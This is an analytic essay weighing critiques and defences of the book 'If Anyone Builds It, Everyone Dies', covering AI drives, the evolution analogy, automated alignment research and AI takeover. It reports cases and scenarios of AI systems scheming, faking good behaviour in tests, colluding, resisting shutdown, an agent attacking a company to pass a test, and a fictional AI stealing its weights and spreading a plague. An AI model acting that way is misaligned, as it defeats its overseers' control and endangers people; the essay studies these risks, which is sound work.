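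Defining "want" this way makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker. Stockfish plans many moves ahead without knowing that it runs on a computer with a power switch. If Stockfish wants to win, an AI can want something without resisting shutdown. If it doesn't, an AI can make long plans without wanting anything. Either way, the chess example doesn't show that an AI would fight its operators.

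The usual reply is that a chess program's training limits what it can learn. Its only input is positions on a board, so it has no opportunity to discover the power switch and would gain nothing by doing so, whereas an AI trained on a huge range of real tasks will learn about computers, companies and itself. This reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's main point. A taxi program that steers well towards the airport will readily take the next passenger to the museum. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still has to explain how steering within a task turns into a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

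*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* comes closest to an explanation. By the time Sable starts on its mathematics problems, training has given it several habits, such as seeking knowledge and skill, probing the limits of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. These habits help with almost any task, so training keeps reinforcing them. An AI could carry them into every situation without having a single final goal. This makes lasting drives plausible but doesn't show that they would be strong enough to override an order to stop.

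*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* argues that building AI that only predicts and never acts probably wouldn't avoid the problem for long. It describes a chatbot that, partway through a joke, changes the punchline because it was trained not to swear. Even an AI trained purely to predict would probably need internal parts that steer its attention to whatever matters most. Sometimes the best way to predict well is to act on the world to make the prediction come true.

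The Changing Lanes reviewer has since moved a little towards the book's view. In a note added when the review was reposted in 2026, the reviewer describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. When Anthropic warned the models that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When Anthropic gave them the same transcripts, with no memory of the first round, and said that positive grades would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades only 3 percent of the time. The reviewer concluded that these models steer by the consequences they expect, which is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one".

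That conclusion is reasonable if the reviewer's account of the test is accurate. The models changed their grades to suit what would happen afterwards, which fits the book's definition of wanting. But they had no memory of the first round, so the test can't show a goal that lasts between tasks. Any person would also recognise the motive, which was to spare someone from punishment. A reader replied that OpenAI's agents gave a much clearer example of AI wanting something when they attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

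### Why would it want the wrong thing?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for alien drives on the claim that engineers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so can reward behaviour without choosing the motives behind it. In the online supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, but it might instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have some mixture of preferences. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn red during training, but a much more powerful AI would do very different things depending on which it had.

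Human evolution is Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that training gives AI alien drives. They cite contraception, an example Soares had used in 2022, and sucralose. Humans evolved to like sweet food because sugar provides energy, and then they invented a sweetener that provides almost none. Nobody could have predicted this from knowing only what natural selection rewards.

The example also connects the two claims about wanting. Prehistoric people who doggedly pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or an attractive mate left more descendants, though none of these is the same as having descendants. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that being tenacious is helpful "even when the target is not quite right". Training can therefore reward an AI's determination without correcting what it is determined to get.

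The fourth chapter develops the point with a fictional chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users so that they keep paying. The authors imagine several versions of what Mink might end up wanting, each with a bigger complication than the last. In the first, Mink wants exactly what its training rewarded. That still goes badly, because a powerful Mink could keep people in captivity and make them easy to delight. In the next, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, which are easier to please than humans. In later versions, its favourite conversations have even less to do with people.

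In the first version of Mink, the training worked perfectly but the company chose a bad target, so a better target would fix it. The later versions would go wrong even with a good target, so only they support the claim about alien drives.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" with human ones. A reader of the Changing Lanes review thought this was close to a contradiction, because if nobody can predict what an AI will want, nobody can know that it won't want something good.

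An AI's goals can be unpredictable and a bad outcome still be likely, if good outcomes are rare enough. A person who buys a lottery ticket can't predict the winning number but can be confident of losing. MacAskill replies that the lottery is the wrong comparison, because developers are trying to hit a target. He says that most directions in which a person could fire a gun would miss, but that this reveals little about somebody who is aiming. At least one defender of the book agrees that the huge number of possible goals proves nothing by itself. The argument also needs evidence that developers' aim is poor, which the comparison with evolution is meant to provide.

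### Is training like evolution?

MacAskill thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of how AI training works, but a bad one for judging how hard alignment is. The basic reason he gives, in a short review on Twitter, is that evolution was never trying to make creatures that would keep maximising their genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

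He adds four things that developers can do and evolution couldn't:

- They can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they have designed to bring out its worst behaviour.
- They can shape an individual mind in detail as it trains, whereas evolution had to choose among random variations in genes.
- They can look inside the AI with interpretability tools, though so far these reveal only part of what is going on.
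- They can train against any general desire to reproduce or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

Kraus makes much the same objection, arguing that no engineer could pause evolution, see how it was going, try some test cases and make changes. He also points out that evolution was not run by companies that needed to sell useful products and obey laws such as the EU's AI Act.

Other critics compare training to breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is less like raw natural selection than the book suggests. Christiano, who has made the same comparison, would expect humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction to show those traits across the whole range of current human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might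 break down only far beyond current human abilities.

Still, Christiano expects it to break down somewhere. His version gives little reassurance about a superintelligence built in a single leap, but a good deal about AIs somewhat smarter than people, which might then help with the next generation of AIs.

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, written before the book, questions whether evolution failed to align humans. It disputes the standard argument's starting claim that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and creatures don't have to pursue it. Evolution selected for particular traits, such as enjoying sex and caring for children, and people still have them. The essay treats this as weak evidence that an AI would keep the values its makers trained into it.

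That reverses the book's main example, but it probably proves less than it seems to, because AI developers also reward particular behaviour in the hope of getting something broader. Even if an AI holds firmly to whatever its training actually rewarded, developers still need to have rewarded the right thing.

The Effective Altruism Forum critic makes the simplest objection, that the natural assumption is that something trained to do a task will come to like it. The barn example is meant to undermine that assumption, but because the painter is invented, it shows only that something could be trained to do a task without coming to like it.

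### What the analogy has to prove

Some defenders of the book think its fourth chapter uses evolution only to support the modest claim that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. They think MacAskill is attacking an argument the chapter doesn't make. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, they would be saying only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

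To extend the argument from foolish developers to all developers, they add that some complications are hard to notice, some are hard to fix, and others appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, reflected on its own preferences and corrected them, or built new AIs. MacAskill would then need his list to show that developers can deal with even these late complications, which his review doesn't discuss.

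Critics reply that few readers would find such a careful structure in a popular book. They also think it leaves out the most important step, in which engineers look at the results of training and make adjustments. Defenders answer that odd goals are hard to spot from behaviour alone, and that patches often fail in new situations. Both claims may be true, but they are about AI engineering, and evolution provides no evidence for them because nobody was correcting its results.

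A second defence is that developers can't rehearse the change an AI would go through in moving from answering questions to being able to seize power. Humans went through the same kind of change when they went from having few options to being able to remake almost anything. A king who suspects that a general might rebel learns little by giving him one battalion at a time. Pretending to give the general absolute power would be equally useless, because he wouldn't believe it.

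This is a serious problem for MacAskill's first point, since watching an AI in many situations doesn't help if the crucial one is missing. But it doesn't affect his other points in the same way. A king who could read some of the general's thoughts and had shaped his character since childhood would know more than he could learn from the battalions, though how much more depends on how good those tools are. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI and wrote a long reply to MacAskill, says the book's view is that such work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill answers that he still can't see how anyone could be so confident of that.

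The defender who concedes the most agrees with MacAskill that developers could train an AI to behave fairly well in unfamiliar situations, but doubts that they will. The defender thinks any responsible plan would give the AI a simple goal that would be safe even if the AI became far more powerful than expected. Developers would train the AI in many settings, including hostile ones, then test it in new and difficult ones, and start again from scratch if it failed. The defender predicts that the first company to build human-level AI will not put much effort into this. If that is the real reason for alarm, the argument relies on a forecast about companies, and the evolution analogy matters much less.

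### Collier's substitution argument

Collier has a different reason to doubt that the way engineers build AI supports the conclusion. She recalls that Yudkowsky expected strange values even from hand-written AIs. Like most researchers in 2006, Yudkowsky saw little promise in deep learning, and he has since admitted that his years of scepticism about neural networks were a mistake. The design of AI systems, the methods of training them and the requirements for progress have all changed completely, yet Collier says he and Soares have come to "the exact same conclusions they always have". She argues that if they reached the same conclusion when AIs were crafted, it can't depend on the fact that engineers now grow them.

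She suspects that the authors use facts about today's AI when the facts help them and rely on pure reasoning when they don't. The objections they answer in their fifth chapter increase her suspicion, because people were already raising all of them in 2008, including the ideas that an ASI might trade with humans or keep them as pets.

But a conclusion can still be justified after one reason for it fails, if there is another good reason. Suppose a man expects to miss his train because the bus drivers are on strike. The strike ends, but then his street floods, so he still expects to miss it. His friends may notice that he always expects to miss his train, and they would be right to check the street. But if it is flooded, he has a good reason, whatever he believed before.

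The same goes for Yudkowsky's two reasons. In 2006, the obstacle was that nobody knew how to write human values in code, or, as Collier remembers it, that the values would change suddenly during takeoff. Now it is that training selects for behaviour and leaves the values behind it to chance. Either reason could be enough to support the general claim that an ASI would have alien values, so that claim doesn't depend on "grown, not crafted". The caveated thesis does depend on it, because that thesis is about current techniques, which grow AIs. The difficulty of writing values in code doesn't support the caveated thesis if nobody plans to write them in code.

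Collier's argument is therefore not a full refutation, but it shows that the new reason needs its own support, and it raises the question of whether growing an AI leads to stranger values than crafting one would. Collier thinks it might lead to more familiar ones, because the most advanced AIs learn from text that humans wrote, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots flatter users until the users become dependent or even psychotic, the explanation is ordinary, since flattery keeps people using the product.

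She is also unimpressed by one of the book's examples of alien behaviour, "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage and became furious when it failed. She says that jealousy is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare, even with 700 million people using ChatGPT every week. She agrees with the authors that the fixes might not work on more powerful systems, but objects that they use the failure as evidence without mentioning the fixes.

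The authors answer the point about human text in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, where they observe that someone can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Similarly, an AI can understand friendliness and imitate friendly people without being friendly. This means we can't quickly infer an AI's values from its good manners. But it doesn't show that imitation has no effect on those values, and it would be surprising if a person who had practised kindness in trillions of words of conversation were totally indifferent to it.

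### How alien is too alien?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, examines the premise at length and partly accepts it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he gives a reason to expect drives less alien than the analogy with evolution would suggest. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. An AI, however, learns very early, from human text, what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. It could understand these ideas without caring about them, but having them early makes them more likely to shape what it cares about.

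He also objects that people who worry about alignment often count Sydney as a sign that the problem is hard, but don't count the scarcity of similar cases since as a sign that it is easier. When he wrote, AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI doing so to pursue a truly strange long-term goal. He added that this could change fast.

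Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current AIs have strange underlying motives and that more powerful ones will too. Some of the private reasoning that researchers have published from OpenAI's models gives him the creepy impression of an alien mind. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows from this. They worry about an AI that pursues long-term goals with enormous power, and he accepts that such an AI could produce a worthless future even if its goals were only slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should aim for something less ambitious, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue.

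An AI like that has more room for error. Image classifiers don't process pictures quite as people do, and carefully altered images that look normal to people can fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many real uses. Similarly, an AI might refuse to seize power for reasons no human would share. The refusal would be just as useful, as long as it held in every dangerous situation the AI actually met.

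On this view, alien drives alone don't lead to the book's conclusion. The drives must also include long-term ambitions strong enough to overcome the AI's reluctance to disobey. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, according to Carlsmith, that an obedient AI is a better first goal than a perfect one, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. Carlsmith admits that these attempts might fail. An AI could obey the letter of its rules and find the nearest harmful plan they don't forbid. It could also fake good behaviour in tests, and strange motives would make its conduct in new situations harder to predict. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on such an AI could work, but he shares their alarm that anyone would have to rely on one.

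## The view that the argument depends on earlier safety work being insufficient

Nobody can build a superintelligence today, so alien drives will be fatal only if developers still can't prevent them once someone can build one. Until then, researchers have time to learn how to give an AI the goals they choose, or at least how to catch one with the wrong goals. The book's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that whatever people learn by then will not be enough. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this premise.

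### Two routes to the title

Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the caveated thesis. His complaint is that the authors also keep stating or implying the uncaveated one. Getting from one to the other takes an extra premise, and he describes two that would do. The simpler argument is this:

1. If anyone built ASI with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. People will build ASI in a world very like today's.
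3. Therefore, everyone will die.

Premise 2 could be true because ASI arrives very soon, or because weaker AIs have little effect on the world before it does. Shlegeris took Yudkowsky and Soares to be arguing this way when he worked with them, and he argued this way himself about five years before the book came out. He now thinks they mean something else, since they don't predict when ASI will come and don't want to claim that weaker AIs will be unimportant. He attributes a longer argument to them:

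1. If anyone built ASI with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. However, the world may be very different by the time anyone builds ASI.
3. Those differences will not change the outcome.
4. Therefore, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident of premise 3, but Shlegeris rejects it. He says the book has almost nothing about that premise or the complication in premise 2.

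Shlegeris pictures ASI arriving in a world that already has much more powerful AI than today's, and may have had it for some time. In that world, researchers have far more experience of getting AIs to do things and are used to seeing AIs take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. All this might be several decades away. He thinks each of these changes gives people opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most safety work should go into using those opportunities.

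A sympathetic reader can therefore accept the caveated thesis and still reject the title, because the thesis doesn't address whether safety work will be sufficient by the time someone builds superintelligence. Similarly, a passenger with a ferry ticket for next summer can believe an inspector who says the half-built ferry would sink if it sailed tomorrow, and still plan to board, because the inspector hasn't said whether the shipyard will finish the job.

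Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the intervening years in their online supplement. But they write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book should stand on its own and cover the entire core argument. If Shlegeris is right that the argument needs premise 3, they should have defended it in the book.

### Does the caveat already answer the objection?

One defence is that the book never makes the leap Shlegeris describes. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) points out that the thesis covers only ASI built with something like the present understanding of AI. If humanity survives because researchers learned enough in time, their understanding will no longer be anything like the present one, and the thesis will still be true. By this standard, someone who expects that much progress in reading AIs' inner workings doesn't disagree with the book.

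Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's, replied that this makes the claim much narrower than the authors intended. He called it a motte and bailey, defending a modest claim under attack and then returning to a bold one. The modest claim is that scaling today's methods directly to superintelligence, with no better understanding, would kill everyone, while the bold one is that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Greenblatt expects companies to have huge amounts of research labour from weaker AIs before anyone builds superintelligence, so he thinks they probably won't still be using today's methods.

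Greenblatt didn't claim that the new methods would be safer, and a commenter called Vaniver asked how it helped to point out that the future would be different, if current techniques looked lethal and later ones might be worse. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't supply the missing premise, because someone who doesn't know whether later methods will be better or worse can't be nearly certain that they will fail.

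Raemon conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques and understanding would have to be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls on governments to halt AI development now. On the narrow reading, its thesis is about present understanding, which supports a halt now only if one also expects understanding to remain inadequate until somebody builds ASI. The caveat protects the thesis from Shlegeris's objection, but the call for a halt still depends on his premise 3.

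In the discussion under *The title is reasonable*, Shlegeris told Soares that it is "definitely not obvious" that the coming changes make things okay, though he thinks they substantially reduce the risk of a takeover. He objects to the book's stronger thesis, but he would fully support a book arguing that survival is uncertain, that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that many of them require every company with a dangerous model to apply safety measures competently. He would also want the public to demand that AI developers keep the chance of extinction extremely low.

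### One attempt, with or without practice

The authors are pessimistic about the intervening years mainly because of the one-shot claim in their chapter "A Cursed Problem". The chapter compares ASI to a space probe, where a mistake might be permanent; a nuclear reactor, where there might be little time or room for error; and computer security, where an opponent searches for the one strange case the designers forgot. ASI would present all three difficulties at once.

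According to Wildeford's summary, which Harms quotes, the authors think humanity is very badly prepared. They see the task as similar to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try, or asking a recent graduate to build a flawless reactor on her first try.

Kraus objects that historical comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but they respond by listing ways in which ASI would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that this is another analogy and could be answered with one of the opposite kind, such as that nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, while ASI's ancestors so far are mostly fairly harmless chat assistants.

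Engineers can't repair a distant space probe, but they can test it for years before launch and study the failures of earlier probes, and many probes work. The comparison therefore shows that the final attempt can't be retried, but not that nobody can prepare for it. According to a footnote in *The title is reasonable*, Christiano and Shlegeris both complain that Yudkowsky blurs this distinction by moving between saying that people must succeed on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything important before it.

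Harms defends only the claim about the first critical try. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he compares ASI to a killer asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Humanity already has spacecraft and a lot of useful knowledge, but it still gets only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. Knowing more beforehand therefore doesn't give people more attempts.

Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares consider any work on current AIs irrelevant. Harms thinks this misrepresents them, since they describe the researchers who study AIs' inner workings as heroes. He imagines Yudkowsky replying that the work is "insufficient" rather than irrelevant, because people can spend a long time on a problem that is too hard for them without getting close to solving it.

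Harms also tries to make the strongest case he can for the gradualist view. He compares it to a role-playing game in which the player fights weak enemies first and gains the skill to face the final boss. Developers would fail often with weaker AIs and learn enough from those failures to succeed with the dangerous ones. He thinks there is some truth in this, as long as the practice doesn't make people overconfident. But he denies that practicing on easier tasks counts as having more than one shot.

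Clara Collier replied that their main disagreement might be over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. She thinks a huge range of AIs would outperform human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity alone. What happens in that range would depend on how people, with or without the help of other AIs, chose to respond. She also objected that the book compares AI with technologies that have very sharp thresholds for critical failure, which makes a sharp threshold for AI seem natural.

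The disagreement partly disappears if Harms's asteroid is not the first. If asteroids arrived every few months, each slightly larger than the last, the early ones would flatten a barn, later ones would flatten a city, and only the hundredth could kill everyone. Harms would be right that humanity has just one attempt at the hundredth, but the crew would already have done something very similar ninety-nine times, which is Collier's point. The one-shot claim is true in this case, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the crew's chances, because those depend on how much their practice helps.

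### Why expect a clean break?

Developers could try to practise on AI in the same way, by using current AIs to help make the next generation safer and then repeating the process. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that an AI weak enough to test without risking everyone's lives is in a different "regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it survived tests on Earth.

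Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first one that marks a point of no return. The book doesn't make the reason clear, so he guesses that its authors may expect machine intelligence to rise sharply past some threshold, as human intelligence did. He thinks this jump is far from certain, and that without it the step-by-step approach could keep working.

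A participant in a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that safe AIs and dangerous ones are two different regimes, but thinks the regimes might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, a further argument would have to show that moving from safe AIs to dangerous ones is risky rather than routine.

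Australia and Mars are both unfamiliar places for a machine built in Ohio, but the move matters only if the new place lacks something the machine depends on, such as air. For an AI, the most important new circumstance is that an attempt to seize power would now succeed. An AI that had behaved well only because it expected to lose would no longer have that reason to behave well, but the change might make no difference to one whose training had made it averse to seizing power.

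The break could therefore be different from the one Kraus suspects. An AI's opportunities can change suddenly while its abilities grow smoothly, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that is almost able to hide its intentions. Developers would then need to know why their AIs behave well, but they can investigate that beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that the investigation would fail.

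Kraus has a related complaint about the story of Sable, in which the rest of the world doesn't seem to adapt as AI improves. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet the company does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this unrealistic even for today's world, and much less plausible in one with AIs as capable as Sable. By the time such AIs exist, people might have lived through job losses, deepfake scams or AI-assisted bioterrorism, and become alarmed enough to act.

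The book's supplement answers that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. One passage that Harms quotes does consider a more cautious world, in which officials argue in a president's office about whether to let the AI build a smarter one. The cautious side wins, but foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it. Harms adds that developers already notice a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. This is a forecast about how people will behave, and the incidents of 2026 have begun to test it.

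### Could AI do the safety research?

The strongest challenge to Shlegeris's premise 3 is the possibility that AIs could do the missing research themselves. Kraus considers this possibly the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against it in the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs could help people see inside other AIs, but say that seeing a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. They think that even a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that an honest one would say so. In their view, the job would take an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust such an AI until someone has solved alignment, the problem it was supposed to solve. In their supplement, they add that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

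Raemon's summary of their case gives several more reasons. There is no good training data for alignment research, because human experts can't agree on which work is useful, let alone grade it automatically. An AI that can carry out months of open-ended research has to keep setting itself new goals and finding ways around obstacles, which will sometimes include obedience. The subject is also unusually dangerous, because an AI studying alignment has to think about how to build a smarter version of itself, which would help it improve itself, and about what humans want, which would help it manipulate them.

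Kraus agrees that today's chatbots are poor candidates for alignment research, since they make things up and have occasionally encouraged delusions. But he finds it hard to rule out AIs in the near future that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues in more detail that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work, including on better ways for people to evaluate what the AIs produce. The essay treats scheming as a further problem, because an AI secretly working against its developers could sabotage the research.

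Greenblatt's plan avoids the book's circular problem because developers would start by aligning AIs just capable enough to replace human safety researchers. He thinks this is much easier than aligning an AI that could align a superintelligence in one step. The first AIs would then align slightly better successors, and so on.

He roughly estimated the plan's chances in the discussion under *The title is reasonable*, assuming that a company never slows down and uses only 5 percent of its resources to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of failing to produce trustworthy AI researchers in the first place at about 25 percent if the company used those resources ideally, and about 70 percent if it used them as he expects companies to.

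If the company succeeds, its AI researchers have to keep safety work on pace with the work of making AI more capable, which gets 95 percent of resources. Greenblatt guessed that this would require the equivalent of 20 years of work by more than 100,000 AIs in parallel, which would take six months at 40 times human speed. More capable AIs might arrive sooner than that, but they could also help speed up the safety work. He put the chance of keeping up at perhaps 80 percent.

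Multiplying Greenblatt's figures gives the whole plan about a 60 percent chance of success with ideal spending (0.75 × 0.8) and about 24 percent with the spending he expects (0.3 × 0.8). He called his own modelling shoddy. He later decided that one of the inputs behind the 70 percent was too pessimistic, although he had begun by saying that he would probably become more worried as he thought the question through. The figures are therefore only one informed person's rough estimates.

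Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this exchange took place, doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without first slowing down. He was responding to an earlier figure of Greenblatt's that was fifty times larger, and he found the smaller one less outlandish but still disagreed. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was too pessimistic. He argued that once AIs are doing all the research, work on making AI more capable will also involve long projects that are hard to check, so it isn't obvious why safety work should fall behind. Greenblatt answered that schemers try to avoid detection, which makes them harder to study than an AI that is merely bad at its job. Shah replied that much safety research doesn't need a real schemer, because researchers can test their methods on models they have deliberately trained or instructed to misbehave.

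Soares also took part and gave two main reasons for rejecting such plans. He thinks people predictably won't learn enough from survivable mistakes to get through the stage where a mistake is fatal. He also thinks the world isn't competent enough. People used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet, and companies now train AIs on servers with internet connections. He also doubts that large amounts of mediocre research can add up to a solution. He said he had tried to put his main objections in the book, but saw too little hope in these plans to give them more space in a popular book.

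His example of the internet is good evidence that companies take risks people once expected them to avoid, but weaker evidence that every such plan will fail, since companies might be careless about one precaution and careful about another.

### Can the work fall short without a jump?

MacAskill doubts that anyone can be confident that safety work will be insufficient. In that work he includes today's research, everything people might do with help from AIs at about human level, and whatever they do with extra time, which they might gain by restricting untrustworthy AIs or even by making deals with them. Yudkowsky and Soares have to believe that all this together would make no meaningful difference to the danger, and that only a global halt would.

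Someone responded by asking how anyone could be confident that the work will be sufficient. This is a fair reply when deciding what to do, since a person who isn't sure that a bridge will hold has a good reason not to drive across it. But MacAskill was questioning Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty, and a person can be unsure that the bridge will hold without being sure that it will collapse.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident partly because their own attempts failed. In a passage Raemon quotes from the supplement, they describe workshops on how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes. The participants were mathematicians, one of them a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none had a really good idea. Raemon thinks the book should have mentioned this, since readers will wonder why they are so sure. Yudkowsky and Soares say the workshops did not exhaust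 the subject and that the world has put far more effort into string theory. A few workshops are some evidence that the problem is hard, but we can't tell from them what a much larger effort would achieve.

A made-up case shows how earlier work could be insufficient without a discontinuity. Suppose that making an ASI safe requires solving 100 separate problems. Researchers solve 8 a year, and every solution still works on the next generation of AI. Progress is perfectly smooth, and after ten years, AI becomes able to take over. Researchers have solved 80 problems by then, and everyone dies because the other 20 are unsolved.

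In a second case, a company tests a tool for detecting deceptive plans by planting some for it to find. The tool catches 99 percent of them in one generation of AI, 98 percent in the next and 97 percent in the one after. The company expects about 96 percent next time and adds enough other safeguards to cover the plans the tool misses. This work is sufficient if the trend continues, but the figure might drop to 5 percent if the next AI starts to reason in a form that the tool can't read. The earlier work would then be inadequate only because of this discontinuity, so in this case the claim that the work is insufficient amounts to the claim that there is a discontinuity.

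The first case shows that Harms can give up the jump and still hold that safety work will fall short. But he then has to explain why the researchers in that case don't wait. They are 20 problems short and solve 8 a year, so a delay of two and a half years would save everyone. Either they don't know about the shortfall, perhaps because they can't tell real solutions from false ones, or they know and somebody goes ahead anyway.

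Both premises are plausible, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for them, but near-certainty about either is hard to justify. How well people can check proposed solutions is partly a research question, and experts such as Greenblatt and Shah disagree about it. Whether somebody goes ahead depends on companies and governments. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of failing to produce trustworthy AI researchers ranges from 25 to 70 percent, depending on how well a company spends the same small safety budget.

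## The view that the argument depends on a misaligned AI being able to kill everyone

If safety work falls short and a company builds a superintelligence with alien drives, two more premises have to hold for everyone to die. The AI has to be able to defeat humanity, and once it has won, it has to leave nobody alive. The first can be true without the second, just as a general can take over a country and leave most of its citizens alive.

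Yudkowsky and Soares argue for extinction in their fifth chapter, "Its Favorite Things", and for takeover in their sixth, "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6* in the book's online supplement, that chapter covers how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. Kraus counts takeover among his three unsettled questions.

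### Would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an ASI to win mainly through better technology. Transformer's *Book Review* praises a passage in which they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. They don't predict which weapon an ASI would use, because the losing side in such encounters usually didn't know the weapon was possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they add that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next hundred years.

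The Aztec comparison shows that technology can decide a war, but the Spaniards arrived with guns that other people had already made. An ASI would have to develop its weapons inside the society it meant to overthrow, using that society's laboratories and electricity. But Cortés also relied on thousands of local allies, and an AI with money could hire people who did not know who they were working for.

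Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable gets past every obstacle, but Kraus thinks each one also shows where people could make a takeover harder. More cautious researchers might have stopped when Sable began to think in a language that their tools couldn't interpret. Better security at the company could have protected the weights, and better security at the laboratories could have prevented the pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could also check a more powerful AI's memories, emails and social media posts for signs of malice.

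Each of these defences raises the level of intelligence a takeover requires. A real Sable would know about them and plan around them, as Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, but that would take more ability than a takeover with no defences in the way. Clara Collier makes this point in her comments on Harms's post, where she calls taking over the world "a two-place function". The outcome depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so she thinks it makes no sense to name an IQ at which an AI becomes able to do it. She prefers *AI 2027* in this respect, because people in that scenario fail for believable human reasons and could have succeeded.

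The defenders might include other AIs. Kraus says there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the agents might collude with one another and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

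This part of the dispute therefore depends on the earlier one about alien drives. Kraus's best defence, a billion AI agents, works only if developers can mostly give AIs the goals they choose. If they can't, the agents might conspire against people instead of guarding them.

Collier asks why all the copies of Sable should stay perfectly aligned with each other throughout the takeover. Copies with the same weights start with the same drives, so their cooperation would be less surprising than an alliance between AIs from rival companies. But copies that spend years learning different things might still develop different drives.

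### How much would slow experiments hold it back?

Collier's most specific doubt is about biology, which plays a large part in the book and in MIRI's earlier discussions. She finds it very plausible that the bioengineering in these stories would simply fail, because the data don't exist or computer simulations aren't accurate enough. The biologists she has asked are extremely sceptical that anyone could do it without many rounds of slow, real-world experiments. She has similar doubts about how far intelligence alone would improve an AI's ability to persuade and predict.

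Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the biologists some support. It responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about what AI smarter than a Nobel laureate could do for biology. The article argues that such an AI might not reach its full potential today, because good datasets are scarce and many of the bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". But it also calls for removing those bottlenecks. Biologists have excellent reasons to do so, and removing each bottleneck would leave a hostile AI with one less obstacle.

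Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they compare research to a shopping trip that takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. Similarly, if a tenth of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast thinker who changed nothing else would finish it only ten times as fast.

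They then argue that a clever AI would also change many other parts of the research. It might find that old data already contain the answer, or run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow one. It might order a single bacterium with the genes to make a hundred drugs instead of asking a laboratory to make each one. It might also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works if any of them is right.

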